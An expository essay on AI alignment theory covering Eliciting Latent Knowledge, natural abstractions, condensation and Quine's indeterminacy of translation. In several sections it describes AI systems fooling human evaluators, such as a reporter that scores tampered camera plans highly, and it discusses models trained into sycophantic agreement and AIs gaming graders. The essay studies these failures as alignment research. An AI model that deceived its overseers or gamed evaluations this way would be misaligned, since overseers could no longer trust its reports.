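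*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes, for simplicity, that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables joined by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. People might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Two very different reporters could then give the same answers in training. The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and reports the matching value of the human variable. The human simulator computes what a person would believe from seeing only the actions and the predicted video.

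| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? | Answer used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens with a picture of the room, then takes it | A diamond | No | Yes | None, or a mistaken "yes" |

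Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its errors. Neither the translator nor the simulator makes errors on the first two kinds of case, so adding more of them would not favour either one. Adding cases of the picture trick makes things worse if the people who label them are fooled. If that happens in 20 of 10,000 training cases, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,980, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no mistakes, to show that the problem remains even when the labels are correct.

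The human simulator is the learner that the optimistic reply recommends. It may understand how people use "diamond" and "in the room", and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" counts a wrong answer as a failure only when the model understands the question. The simulator becomes dangerous when it is combined with a search for plans. If the vault's AI chooses plans that get good answers from the reporter, a reporter that simulates human judgment gives the highest scores to plans that fool people.

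The authors worried that an AI's concepts would differ from people's in messy ways that nobody could describe as a higher or lower level of abstraction. As an example, they gave the inner workings of language models, where people only partly recognize the computation. They did not expect a clean mismatch, such as an AI that thinks in vibrating strings where people think in atoms. They were unsure whether matching the two networks made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

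### Training proposals and their counterexamples

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" searches for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible case where it would produce the wrong reporter. Even one improbable case is enough to reject the method, because the goal is a method that works regardless of how the predictor operates internally.

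An obvious first step is to improve the training answers by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct answers. This would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics nobody knows.

AI assistants could help people learn the physics. But doing science in a way people can follow might take far more computation than training the predictor did, so the predictor could still model physics that people don't understand. People could instead adopt whichever network makes the best predictions, without working out the physics themselves. That could bring back the mismatch of concepts, because the network might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people would then be able to label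 only the video.

Other proposals try to penalize some feature that the simulator has and the translator lacks. After publishing the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") sorts most of the 197 entries into families and gives counterexamples. Thirty-two entries won prizes for overcoming the counterexamples already listed, which did not require solving the problem. The table gives the main penalties and rewards from both rounds.

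| Training rule | Why it might favour the translator | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of a person, the translator only definitions of human concepts | The predictor is so large that translating from it takes a longer description than a person does |
| Penalize computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | A person's inferences in the training cases are quick to compute |
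| Penalize use of late steps in the predictor's computation | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | What people will believe becomes clear before what will happen |
| Penalize reporters that work with many predictors | The simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | The simulator includes a check that makes it give nonsense with any predictor but its own |
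| Penalize inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator reports tampering only where people could notice it | The reporter computes which set of stories would pass the checks |
| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers carry useful information about the predictor's state | The answers carry a code in details that people can't check |
| Penalize abrupt changes of answer | The simulator's answer flips once tampering is too quick for the camera | The predictor stores facts in something like sentences, where adding "not" changes everything |

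The penalty on late steps can fail in narrow cases. For example, a robber might first fix a false picture over the lens, then take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the picture is up, what people will believe is settled, but whether the robber will steal the diamond is not. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either fact will answer "yes" early, with little penalty, and will be wrong whenever the robber goes ahead.

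These counterexamples show that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail. An ordinary predictor might not have the structure that a given counterexample requires, and several penalties together might work well enough in practice. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case was possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center later found that most prize entries explored approaches it had already considered.

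More recent work has had more modest aims. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) still took the translator and the simulator as a motivation, but tested a partial remedy. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator, including its faults, so the model learns to satisfy evaluators of varying quality. In use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data, and the model's builders hope that it can extend the pattern to this one.

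In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and the training rewarded it for agreeing even with wrong answers. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 21.6 per cent when the prompts described the evaluator. But in three of the nine runs with those prompts, the model kept its original tendency to agree. In another experiment, on politically slanted writing, the method raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent, while the original model, which had never seen the slanted data, scored 82 per cent. Harris and colleagues present both as small proofs of concept. The experimenters knew what was wrong with the feedback in both cases and could describe it in the prompt, whereas someone fooled by a picture placed over a camera lens would not know what to write.

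### Using the teacher's beliefs to correct her feedback

Predicting what the teacher believes can also help the learner correct for her mistakes. In Lang and Forré's scheme, a person's score reflects the features she believes are present, so a learner that knows her beliefs can attribute the score to those features rather than to what really happened.

A reduced version of one of their examples shows how this works. A reviewer scores computer code on whether it works, whether it is simple and whether it has a security hole. She gives 3 points to program A, which she believes works but is neither simple nor insecure, and 4 points to program B, which she believes works and is simple. The learner concludes that working code is worth 3 points and simplicity 1. But program A has a security hole that she missed. Her scores therefore don't reflect what she thinks of security holes, and a learner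 that gave them 10 points would still fit her feedback perfectly.

Now suppose she also scores program C, which works but has a hole she notices, and gives it −2. A hole must therefore be worth −5. The learner can then value program A at 3 − 5 = −2, although she gave it 3 and still doesn't know about its hole.

Lang and Forré prove a general form of this result. A learner that knows a person's features and beliefs can recover her values except for differences that would leave all her feedback unchanged. No such differences remain if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has at some point believed she saw. The learner may still be able to recover her values if she misjudges many cases, but it can't infer from her feedback alone how much she dislikes a kind of flaw she never notices.

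Nobody has a list of a real person's features, so they also ask when a learner could use its own instead. They prove that it can if its features are rich enough, meaning that a single linear map (one that builds each human feature as a weighted sum of the learner's) converts the learner's description of events into the person's true features and its model of her beliefs into her actual beliefs. This map has to exist, but nobody has to find it. If her feedback also leaves nothing uncertain within the learner's model, any reward on the learner's features that reproduces her feedback gives the right value to everything.

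The theorem gives precise conditions under which a mismatch of concepts would be harmless, but they are strong. Values have to add up over features, the learner needs the person's exact scores, and its model of her beliefs has to be right. A linear translation must also exist, which is part of what believers in alien concepts deny. The authors are encouraged by research finding that language models represent many human concepts linearly.

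The paper suggests using a large model's internal activity as the learner's features, and a second version of the model to stand in for what the person believes. The second version might be the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or a less capable version from earlier in training. Researchers would fit the reward to the person's scores using the second version, then apply it to the full model's features to judge what really happened. The paper calls matching the person's beliefs the most speculative part, because a model that imitates her answers may not represent the world as she does.

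### What the learner tracks when the human is gone

Commenters on Wentworth's 2024 post debated the same optimistic reply, using his example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Wentworth asked why such an AI would ever use human concepts. In an exam, it could model the grader as a physical system and predict which marks the grader would make on the page, which might earn a better score than reading the questions as people mean them.

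One commenter answered that an AI's lack of human concepts makes no difference if it always does as well as it would with them. Wentworth replied that "as well" is measured by the goal as the AI represents it. If people told the AI to improve a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation, its concepts of "company" and "accept" might match theirs only in familiar conditions. The commenter thought the AI could settle this by predicting how people would answer if asked whether something counted as the company.

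Another participant agreed, as long as there was a real person to predict. If the system misjudges an overseer who is present, her actual verdict reveals the error. When no overseer is present, there is no verdict, and the answer to "Would she accept this?" depends on whatever the system learned to compute.

Suppose training rewards an AI for matching a philosopher's verdicts. The AI might learn to model his beliefs, or to predict the sound waves in one part of his room, or to predict the contents of a computer memory that stores his works. All three methods give the same verdicts during training. After the philosopher leaves, an AI that learned to predict the sound waves could keep computing a function of the air in the room that no longer has anything to do with ethics, and choose actions that maximize it.

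A critic with a background in machine learning thought it odd to emphasize the human's absence. He argued that an AI that predicts philosophers' books gets constant practice at extracting their opinions from quantum fields, and that engineers normally choose models by how well they fit data about the past, whether or not the people concerned are still around. He saw the scenario as ordinary poor generalization, which does not require alien concepts, and added that someone could always be present. His opponent replied that nobody will watch everything a deployed system does, and that experimenters can't run a test from which they are absent.

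The critic seems right that removing the human is one case of a general problem, since a learner with human concepts could also generalize badly. But alien concepts probably make the problem worse. A learner with alien concepts has no more reason to settle on the philosopher than on sound waves or computer memory, while one that already has the concept of a person has less reason to settle on a patch of air.

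The claim that nobody can test for the failure also looks too strong. The system could commit to a verdict before a random draw decides whether anyone asks the philosopher. It couldn't tell which verdicts people would check, so the unchecked ones should be about as accurate as the checked ones. This would not help with plans that nobody could judge even if asked, like those in the vault.

Predicting the teacher's verdicts perfectly would not make an AI aim for good ones. Another commenter distinguished an AI that can predict how things score in human terms from one that aims to choose things that score well. An AI will tend to learn to predict these scores because doing so lowers its prediction error and is useful for manipulating people, but this does not give it that aim. He gave the example of his neighbour, who would be very happy to receive $10,000 from him but has no way of making him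 want to hand it over.

The commenter on the other side thought that an AI capable of taking over the world would almost certainly simulate people's reactions to its plans, or keep some people around to ask. Such an AI probably would foresee people's objections, but it would have a reason to change its plans only if its goal already included their approval or if they could still stop it. The commenter with the neighbour thought that builders could put human approval into a powerful AI's goal only if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true.

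## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its theorems

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what is useful for prediction. Someone who thinks of a computer as a circuit of logical switches ignores almost everything about its electrons but can still predict what it will print. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different minds should share concepts that are summaries of this kind. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, describes these concepts as relatively low-dimensional, meaning that each can be specified with relatively few numbers.

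The hypothesis combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. One is that, regardless of what minds are in the world, most of the detail in one place has no predictable effect on things far away, so a small summary keeps nearly everything that matters at a distance. For example, a cat's position and direction determine what happens to a mouse running from it, but the effects of a single hair soon disappear in noise, so the mouse doesn't need to know where each hair is.

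Wentworth supported this claim with his telephone theorem, named after the game in which children whisper a message along a line. Each child hears only the previous one, so information about the original message can shrink along the line but never grow. Since it can't fall below zero, it has to level off. Whatever remains far down the line then passes from child to child almost perfectly. But the theorem doesn't show that what remains is small, which the claim requires. Three researchers pointed this out in a 2023 review of Wentworth's work, and he agreed that he had overstated what he had proved.

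Another claim is that many kinds of mind find the same summaries. Almost any small patch of a turning gear is enough to estimate its speed and temperature, and therefore infinitely many combinations of the two, such as speed times temperature or speed squared times temperature. If every mind used a different combination, they could all know the same facts about the gear and have no concepts in common. For the hypothesis to hold, there must be a fairly short list of summaries, such as speed and temperature, from which most minds choose.

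Researchers haven't settled which minds the hypothesis covers. Wentworth has suggested that it covers distributed systems produced by local selection pressures, which would include brains and neural networks, since many small improvements shaped both. A sceptic in the discussion of the 2023 review complained that a claim about "most" minds is hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any mind that lacks a concept as an exception.

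Finally, the hypothesis holds that people's everyday concepts are mostly natural summaries. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the meanings a word could have almost completely before they hear it. This is good evidence that people divide up the world in similar ways, but it doesn't show that an AI would too, because all babies have human brains. Value learning also needs the claim to hold for concepts such as fairness, and it could be true of trees and temperatures but not of concepts like these.

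### When one agent's concept determines another's

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values of two observable parts of it, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice explains these observations with a latent variable Λᴬ. Bob uses Λᴮ, which may be completely different, because models with different internal structures can make identical predictions. This problem is associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

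Alice wants a guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whichever variable Bob uses. Someone who knew the value of Bob's variable could then work out the value of hers. If Alice is a teacher and Bob a learner, the guarantee means that the learner's variable contains all the information in the teacher's concept.

Each agent's latent has to explain completely why the two observables are related. This condition is called mediation:

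P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

For someone who knows Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. For example, a run of sixes on a biased die makes another six more likely, but not for someone who already knows the bias.

A second condition, redundancy, is that either observable is enough to determine Λ:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

In a photograph of a red bicycle, either of two small patches of the frame is enough to reveal its colour. Real cases usually satisfy this condition only approximately. The errors are the conditional entropies H(Λ | *X*₁) and H(Λ | *X*₂), the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain once *X*₁ or *X*₂, respectively, is known. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

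The main theorem rests on the fact that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Λ mediates between two patches of the photograph, and either patch reveals whether the bicycle is red or blue. Take one value of Λ, and let *p* be the probability of red given that value. The patches are independent given Λ, so the colours they reveal are independent too, and the chance that one patch shows red and the other blue is 2*p*(1 − *p*). But the patches always agree, so this chance must be zero, and *p* is either 0 or 1. Each value of Λ therefore determines the colour.

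Half of the translation theorem follows directly. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent, which is a mediator by assumption, determines it.

For the other half, suppose that Alice has her guarantee. It must hold for every latent Bob could use, including *X*₁ itself, which trivially mediates because *X*₂ adds no information about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her latent must be a function of *X*₂ too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and it was already a mediator, so it is natural. Alice thus has the guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

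The guarantee requires only Alice's latent to be natural. If the teacher's concept is natural, the guarantee holds even when the learner's latent contains a lot of irrelevant detail, as long as the learner's latent explains the connection between the observables. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how the agents label their values.

### Temperature and a biased coin

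In a container of gas at equilibrium, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two small regions some distance apart. Each region contains enough molecules to estimate the temperature very precisely, and the two estimates will almost certainly agree, so the temperature is approximately redundant. It also approximately mediates between the regions, because the molecules move chaotically and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one region by examining the other. Even if an alien physicist had never thought of temperature, any variable that explained why the regions are related would have to determine the temperature.

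Wentworth and Lorell also give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is approximately redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches.

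The majorities in the two batches are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and about 6 per cent of the possible biases are in that range. For those coins, the second batch leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so the average uncertainty over all coins should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

The approximate form of the theorem limits the uncertainty about the majority that remains once the bias is known. The limit is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has one bit of uncertainty, so knowing the bias removes most of it. The actual remaining uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

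The majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't explain everything the batches have in common. Two batches with more heads than tails might both have about 510 heads or both about 900. The bias comes closer, but no batch of 1,000 flips can reveal it exactly. Carol could round it to make it easier to determine from each batch, but this would leave more of the connection between the batches unexplained.

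### A translation can exist and be out of reach

The guarantee is weaker than what "translation" usually means. Suppose Bob has no concept of temperature and stores the position and velocity of every molecule in the first region. His latent still determines the temperature, because anyone could calculate it from the velocities. Bob has the information without the concept, like Wentworth's imaginary AI that models the world as quantum fields.

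The calculation is easy for a gas, but other translations might not be. The 2023 reviewers raised this problem for all of Wentworth's results at the time, which concerned how much information a mind has, not how the mind stores it. For example, the product of two large prime numbers completely determines them, but recovering them from it can be practically impossible. A learner could in principle store a teacher's concept in a form just as hard to read.

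Wentworth accepted the objection and said he had spent most of the previous month on it. The objection still applies to the 2025 theorem, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a translator for the AI that guards the diamond would be short enough for training to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the related difficulty that agents who share natural latents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

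There is also an informal reason to expect real systems to represent natural latents directly. The natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every mediator determines it. This should make it useful to a system that predicts one thing from another and can pass only limited information along the way. It is also the largest redundant variable, which suits a system whose conclusions must not depend too much on any single input.

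Brains and neural networks probably face both pressures, so this seems plausible, but it isn't a theorem. A commenter on the 2023 review argued that the programme needed learning theory, which studies how much data and computation it takes to learn something. Whether all minds learn the same abstractions depends partly on which abstractions they can learn.

### What Alice and Bob must already agree on

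The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probabilities to the two observables. They may disagree about everything else, so the assumption is fairly mild for tables and trees. It is harder to accept when the learner knows much more than the teacher. The man who takes antibiotics for a cold expects to recover sooner, while a learner with medical knowledge expects no difference. People want help from a powerful AI largely because it predicts better than they do, so the assumption is likely to fail in some of the cases that matter most.

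Alice and Bob must also divide the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂ in the same way. The 2023 reviewers showed that a different division can remove a redundancy, using the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If the two variables are the particles' positions, either one reveals the side, so the side is redundant. A physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so the redundancy is gone, although nothing about the particles has changed.

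Wentworth replied that physics gives a strongly preferred way to divide things up, because causes act locally and an evolving agent's senses don't normally mix the states of distant patches of space. One reviewer was still doubtful, because centre of mass and distance seem like reasonable variables. Wentworth's reply seems strongest for a mind that learns through eyes or cameras. It has less force for a language model that learns from text, or for concepts such as marriage and debt, whose instances aren't patches of space.

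Even if the agents agree about all this, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read from each observable alone and accounts for everything the observables have in common. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two towns, and the towns have the same weather on 90 per cent of days. Every combination of wet and dry sometimes occurs, so only a constant can be read exactly from either town's weather alone, and a constant can't explain why the towns usually have the same weather.

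Alice explains the agreement between the two towns by a weather front, which each town independently matches on about 95 per cent of days. Bob's model has no fronts. He predicts the second town's weather from the first's, expecting them to match nine days in ten. Alice and Bob make identical predictions, but knowing Bob's variable, the weather in the first town, still leaves about 0.3 of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's front.

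The result would change if the front covered a hundred towns. Alice and Bob could then treat fifty of them as *X*₁ and the other fifty as *X*₂. Either half would reveal the front almost perfectly, so the front would be very nearly a natural latent. More evidence of a concept can make it natural if both agents group the evidence suitably. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping for rolls of a die, because their error bounds get worse as the number of separate observables grows.

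### Criticism of the wider programme

The 2023 reviewers agreed that it matters a great deal for alignment whether AI systems share human concepts, but they were less convinced that the existing theory was a good way to find out. Wentworth had described the theory's core as 80 per cent complete, and the reviewers listed several pieces they thought were missing.

One of their complaints was that the theorems dealt with infinite limits. The telephone theorem concerns what remains infinitely far down the line, but most useful concepts matter only within some range. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed and said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. *Natural Latents* makes progress here because its theorems apply to finite systems and give explicit error bounds.

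The reviewers also worried that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, though he had started the theoretical work partly to make such tests possible. He replied that he had run small checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits, and that he was trying to reach the right answers quickly, which didn't require convincing outsiders. He thought it was hard to tell, before the theory was clear, whether an experiment measured the right thing. This is a reasonable way to choose one's own research, but it gives other people little reason to believe the hypothesis.

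One of the reviewers later said that he and Wentworth had hardly disagreed on the details, yet Wentworth's writing was still "wildly more optimistic" than his own view. He also thought researchers discussed natural abstractions much less than when the review came out.

### A value that is not redundant

The theorem could apply to gases and weather fronts without applying to anything people value. Suppose Ann and Ben each get one or two cups of juice, decided by separate coin tosses. Their parent cares only whether the amounts are equal.

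Someone who sees only Ann's juice can't tell whether the division is fair, since Ben is equally likely to have the same amount or a different one. The same is true of someone who sees only Ben's. Fairness is therefore not at all redundant, because a full bit of uncertainty about it remains after either observation. The two amounts are also independent, so there is no connection between them for a latent variable to explain. A learner could predict the amounts just as well without representing fairness.

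The learner could still compute fairness from the two amounts. But there are seven ways to sort the four possible outcomes into two groups, and the statistics of the juice don't single out "equal or unequal", so the learner would have to get this grouping from the parent's feedback. Many ordinary concepts are like this. A reader of the 2023 review gave the example of the number three, which no one could infer from any one of the rug, the sweater or the bottle of water on a floor.

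A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the observables should be the family's behaviour rather than the two amounts. When the division is unfair, Ann complains, Ben looks smug and the parent steps in, and any one of these reveals the unfairness. Fairness might then be a natural latent over that behaviour. In a discussion of Wentworth's work, a commenter similarly suggested that an unnatural concept can become natural if influential agents use it, because that use affects events elsewhere.

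This reply works better for judgments of fairness than for fairness itself. If Ben secretly gets an extra cup, Ann doesn't complain and the parent doesn't step in. The family behaves just as it would after a fair division, so the variable that links these reactions is whether anyone noticed something unfair. A learner has good reason to represent that variable, but it is the variable a human simulator would report.

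Real fairness is less isolated than in this example. It is connected to need, effort, promises and past treatment, and these connections may give it some of the redundancy that the juice lacks. Someone would have to show this for fairness and for each of the other things people value.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, derives shared concepts in another way. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk whose clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with any of the relevant tags. The less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better the set of notebooks.

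If answers about fluids and answers about animal populations both use differential equations, keeping differential equations in a separate notebook lets a clerk who needs both answers fetch that material only once. Ordinary compression gives no incentive to separate material this way, because it minimizes the length of the whole record. The result can be a block of symbols that nobody can use without decoding all of it.

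*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from two on that topic, "cat" and "dog" for animals or "hammer" and "saw" for tools. The example contains 4 bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to fetch under three ways of filing them.

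| How the information is filed | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic in a notebook for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic in a notebook for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second method always achieves the minimum. The topic is also a natural latent over the three words, since any one of them reveals it and the words are independent given the topic.

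Eisenstat proved a theorem about any two filing systems that achieve the minimum for every set of questions. A notebook in one system, together with every notebook that has all of its tags and more, contains the same information as the corresponding bundle in the other system, though the two systems may distribute that information differently among the notebooks. A further theorem covers systems that come close to the minimum.

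*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. A natural latent becomes the notebook with every tag. Condensation also allows notebooks at intermediate levels, which suits concepts that form a hierarchy. In one example, points on a plane form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good condensation has one variable for the centre of each cluster and one for the centre of each group.

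But Demski notes that some data has no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. The juice is an example if "Is it fair?" is one of the visitor's questions. Ann's amount, Ben's amount and the fairness of the division are one bit each, and any two of them determine the third, so together they contain 2 bits. With three separate notebooks, the clerk has to fetch 3 bits when the visitor asks all three questions. With both amounts in a single notebook, the clerk fetches only 2 bits, but has to fetch both even when one would answer the question. No system achieves the minimum for every set of questions, so the exact theorem doesn't apply.

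Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for weaker conditions that would still produce useful agreement. He considers a picture of a tree, where one variable gives the tree's rough shape and others fill in its branches. The rough shape may be impossible to work out without seeing the branches, so the variables don't separate cleanly. In cases like this, he hopes to show that a few variables in one model determine each variable in the other, even without a one-to-one match. He would also like to find less artificial examples.

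Demski lists other limits. The theory ignores how much computation is required, so it has the same trouble with hard-to-read translations as the theorem on natural latents. The rule that a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag is also important to the results but hard to justify on other grounds.

Tests have only just begun. Kirchner used the filing cost to compare ways of extracting features from small language models, and the results seemed sensible. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that are mostly switched off, did best on the opening words of children's stories. An older statistical method did better when the shared information was a choice among fifty words. Kirchner did not test whether two good systems would end up with the same concepts, which is the claim that matters here.

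Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. He is more interested in what different agents have in common. Demski observes that the mathematics of condensation doesn't yet reflect this preference, since it also picks out a correct set of variables when its conditions hold.

Demski treats the observables as questions that an agent wants to answer. On this view, two agents with different questions could still organize the same world differently, even if both did so perfectly. An AI would therefore have a reason to share people's value concepts if it had to answer the questions people ask about values, but much less reason if it only had to predict the weather.

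### Alignment by default

Wentworth has called the most hopeful conclusion from the natural abstraction hypothesis "alignment by default." If what people value is a natural abstraction, a system that learns to predict the world will learn the concept, or something close to it, without anyone explaining it. Its builders would then only have to direct its planning at that concept. The 2023 reviewers thought that even simple, rather hacky methods might work in an especially fortunate version of this scenario.

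Learning the right concept would also take less feedback. If a system has a list of 1,000 natural concepts that includes the right one, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers could be enough to identify that concept, whereas a concept with a very long translation would need millions.

*Convergence of abstractions*, a research group's account of why it studies the subject, describes a more cautious version. The group imagines a system whose world model contains a sufficiently accurate representation of human values, and a relatively simple optimizer that targets this representation. It considers this far from sufficient as a plan for building a safe superintelligence, but thinks it could be a stage in a more gradual plan.

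For any of this to work, human values would have to be natural as a whole, not just in their ingredients. People, pain and promises may all be natural abstractions. But people also trade these things off, for instance when keeping a promise would hurt someone, and the rate at which they do so resembles the arbitrary mixtures of a gear's speed and temperature. Nothing outside human minds gives a learner a reason to prefer one rate to another, so it would have to find the right one in human behaviour, as Bushnaq expects a good predictor to do. Different people may well have different rates.

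The feedback would also have to favour what people value over what they approve of, though approval may be the more natural concept. Approval shows in what people say, buy and vote for, while a hidden harm may leave no sign that anyone notices. A system with exactly the right concept would still have to be made to aim at it.

Finally, a nearly right concept would have to be good enough for a system that searches hard for the best plan. The theorem gives only limited assurance of this because its errors are averages over the cases that the agents expect. Carol's error is only 0.058 bits because nearly fair coins are rare. If she searched for coins whose two majorities differ, she would find nearly fair ones, for which the error is close to a full bit.

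## Quine's indeterminacy and what feedback leaves open

The argument that mismatched concepts make learned values go wrong assumes that a teacher can judge only finitely many cases. If that were the only problem, more feedback would steadily reduce it. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the stronger claim that two people could translate a foreign speaker in incompatible ways that both fit everything the speaker would ever say or do, and that there would be no fact about which translation was right. If something similar is true of values, even endless feedback could leave a learner with several rival accounts of what its teacher wants.

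### Radical translation

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. With no interpreter, she can rely only on what she observes of the speakers and their surroundings. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". She writes down "Rabbit" as a guess and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations.

The linguist has to ask questions as well as listen, because a speaker who volunteers one word at a time may never call a rabbit an animal, though he would agree that it is one if asked. She must also guess which of his answers, "Evet" or "Yok", means yes. If she repeats his own remarks back to him and he usually answers "Evet", then "Evet" probably means yes.

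Quine defines a sentence's stimulus meaning as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to accept or reject it. These are patterns of light and sound reaching the senses, not objects, so a convincing fake rabbit counts the same as a real one. "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit", but also as "undetached rabbit part", because anyone who sees a rabbit also sees part of one, and as "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Three linguists could therefore write three different translation manuals that fit the speaker's answers equally well.

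An obvious test is to point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to rule out translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part". But the linguist has to translate "is the same as" too, and the speaker's phrase might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a long dispute over whether reinterpreting phrases in this way always works. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed more demanding versions of the test, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard thought that a rival translation manual could always accommodate them. The dispute was still unsettled when Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, pointed to a gap in the argument.

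### From assent to approval

Quine distinguished between uncertainty about what a word refers to, a deeper uncertainty about whole sentences, and the ordinary fact that different theories can fit the same data. Each has a counterpart for a learner that receives approvals, such as the household robot whose owner wants a clean table.

| What the evidence leaves open | For the linguist | For the robot |
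|---|---|---|
| Reference | "Gavagai" may refer to rabbits, rabbit parts or rabbit stages, and the same sentences come out true | The owner's approval may concern tables or table stages, and the robot predicts the same approvals |
| Translation of whole sentences | Two manuals attribute different theories to the speaker, and a sentence can be true on one and false on the other | Two accounts of her values fit everything she would approve, but disagree about whether a table with hidden crumbs is good |
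| Theory | Different theories of nature fit the same observations | Different models of the kitchen and its owner fit the same camera images and approvals |

Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines translation only in the way it underdetermines any theory. Evidence never singles out one theory of trees, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation remains undetermined even after we adopt a theory of nature. That theory settles the facts about trees, but two linguists who both accept it can still attribute different theories to the speaker they are translating.

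To see Quine's point in the robot's case, suppose the robot can predict everything its owner will do, including that she will approve of a cloth spread over crumbs unless she lifts it. She may want a clean table and be fooled by the cloth, or she may want a table that looks clean to her. She will be annoyed if she lifts the cloth, but this fits both accounts, because the table is dirty and no longer looks clean. She could say that she cares about the crumbs themselves, but on Quine's view the robot would have to translate that sentence too.

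Most people would trust the owner's answer, and several critics of Quine have similarly objected that his view denies people any special authority about what they mean. His conclusion also depends on counting only behaviour as evidence. Someone who thinks that facts about the owner's mind settle what she wants will say that there is a right answer but it is hard to discover. But this disagreement makes little difference to the robot, which must act on one account or the other and can't use her approvals to choose between them.

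### Grue

Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about generalizing from cases. Suppose "grue" applies to green things up to some future time *t* and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support both the prediction that emeralds will look green after *t* and the prediction that they will look blue. Similarly, the robot's owner might seem to want "a clean table until I stop checking, and a covered one afterwards". Waiting until *t* would test any one such rule, but there is always another with a later date.

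Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the concepts one starts with. Someone's basic concepts could be grue and bleen, where "bleen" applies to blue things up to *t* and to green things after it. For them, "green" is the complicated word, since it means "grue until *t* and bleen afterwards". A robot and its owner who start from different concepts could therefore both prefer the simplest rule that fits the evidence and still choose different rules.

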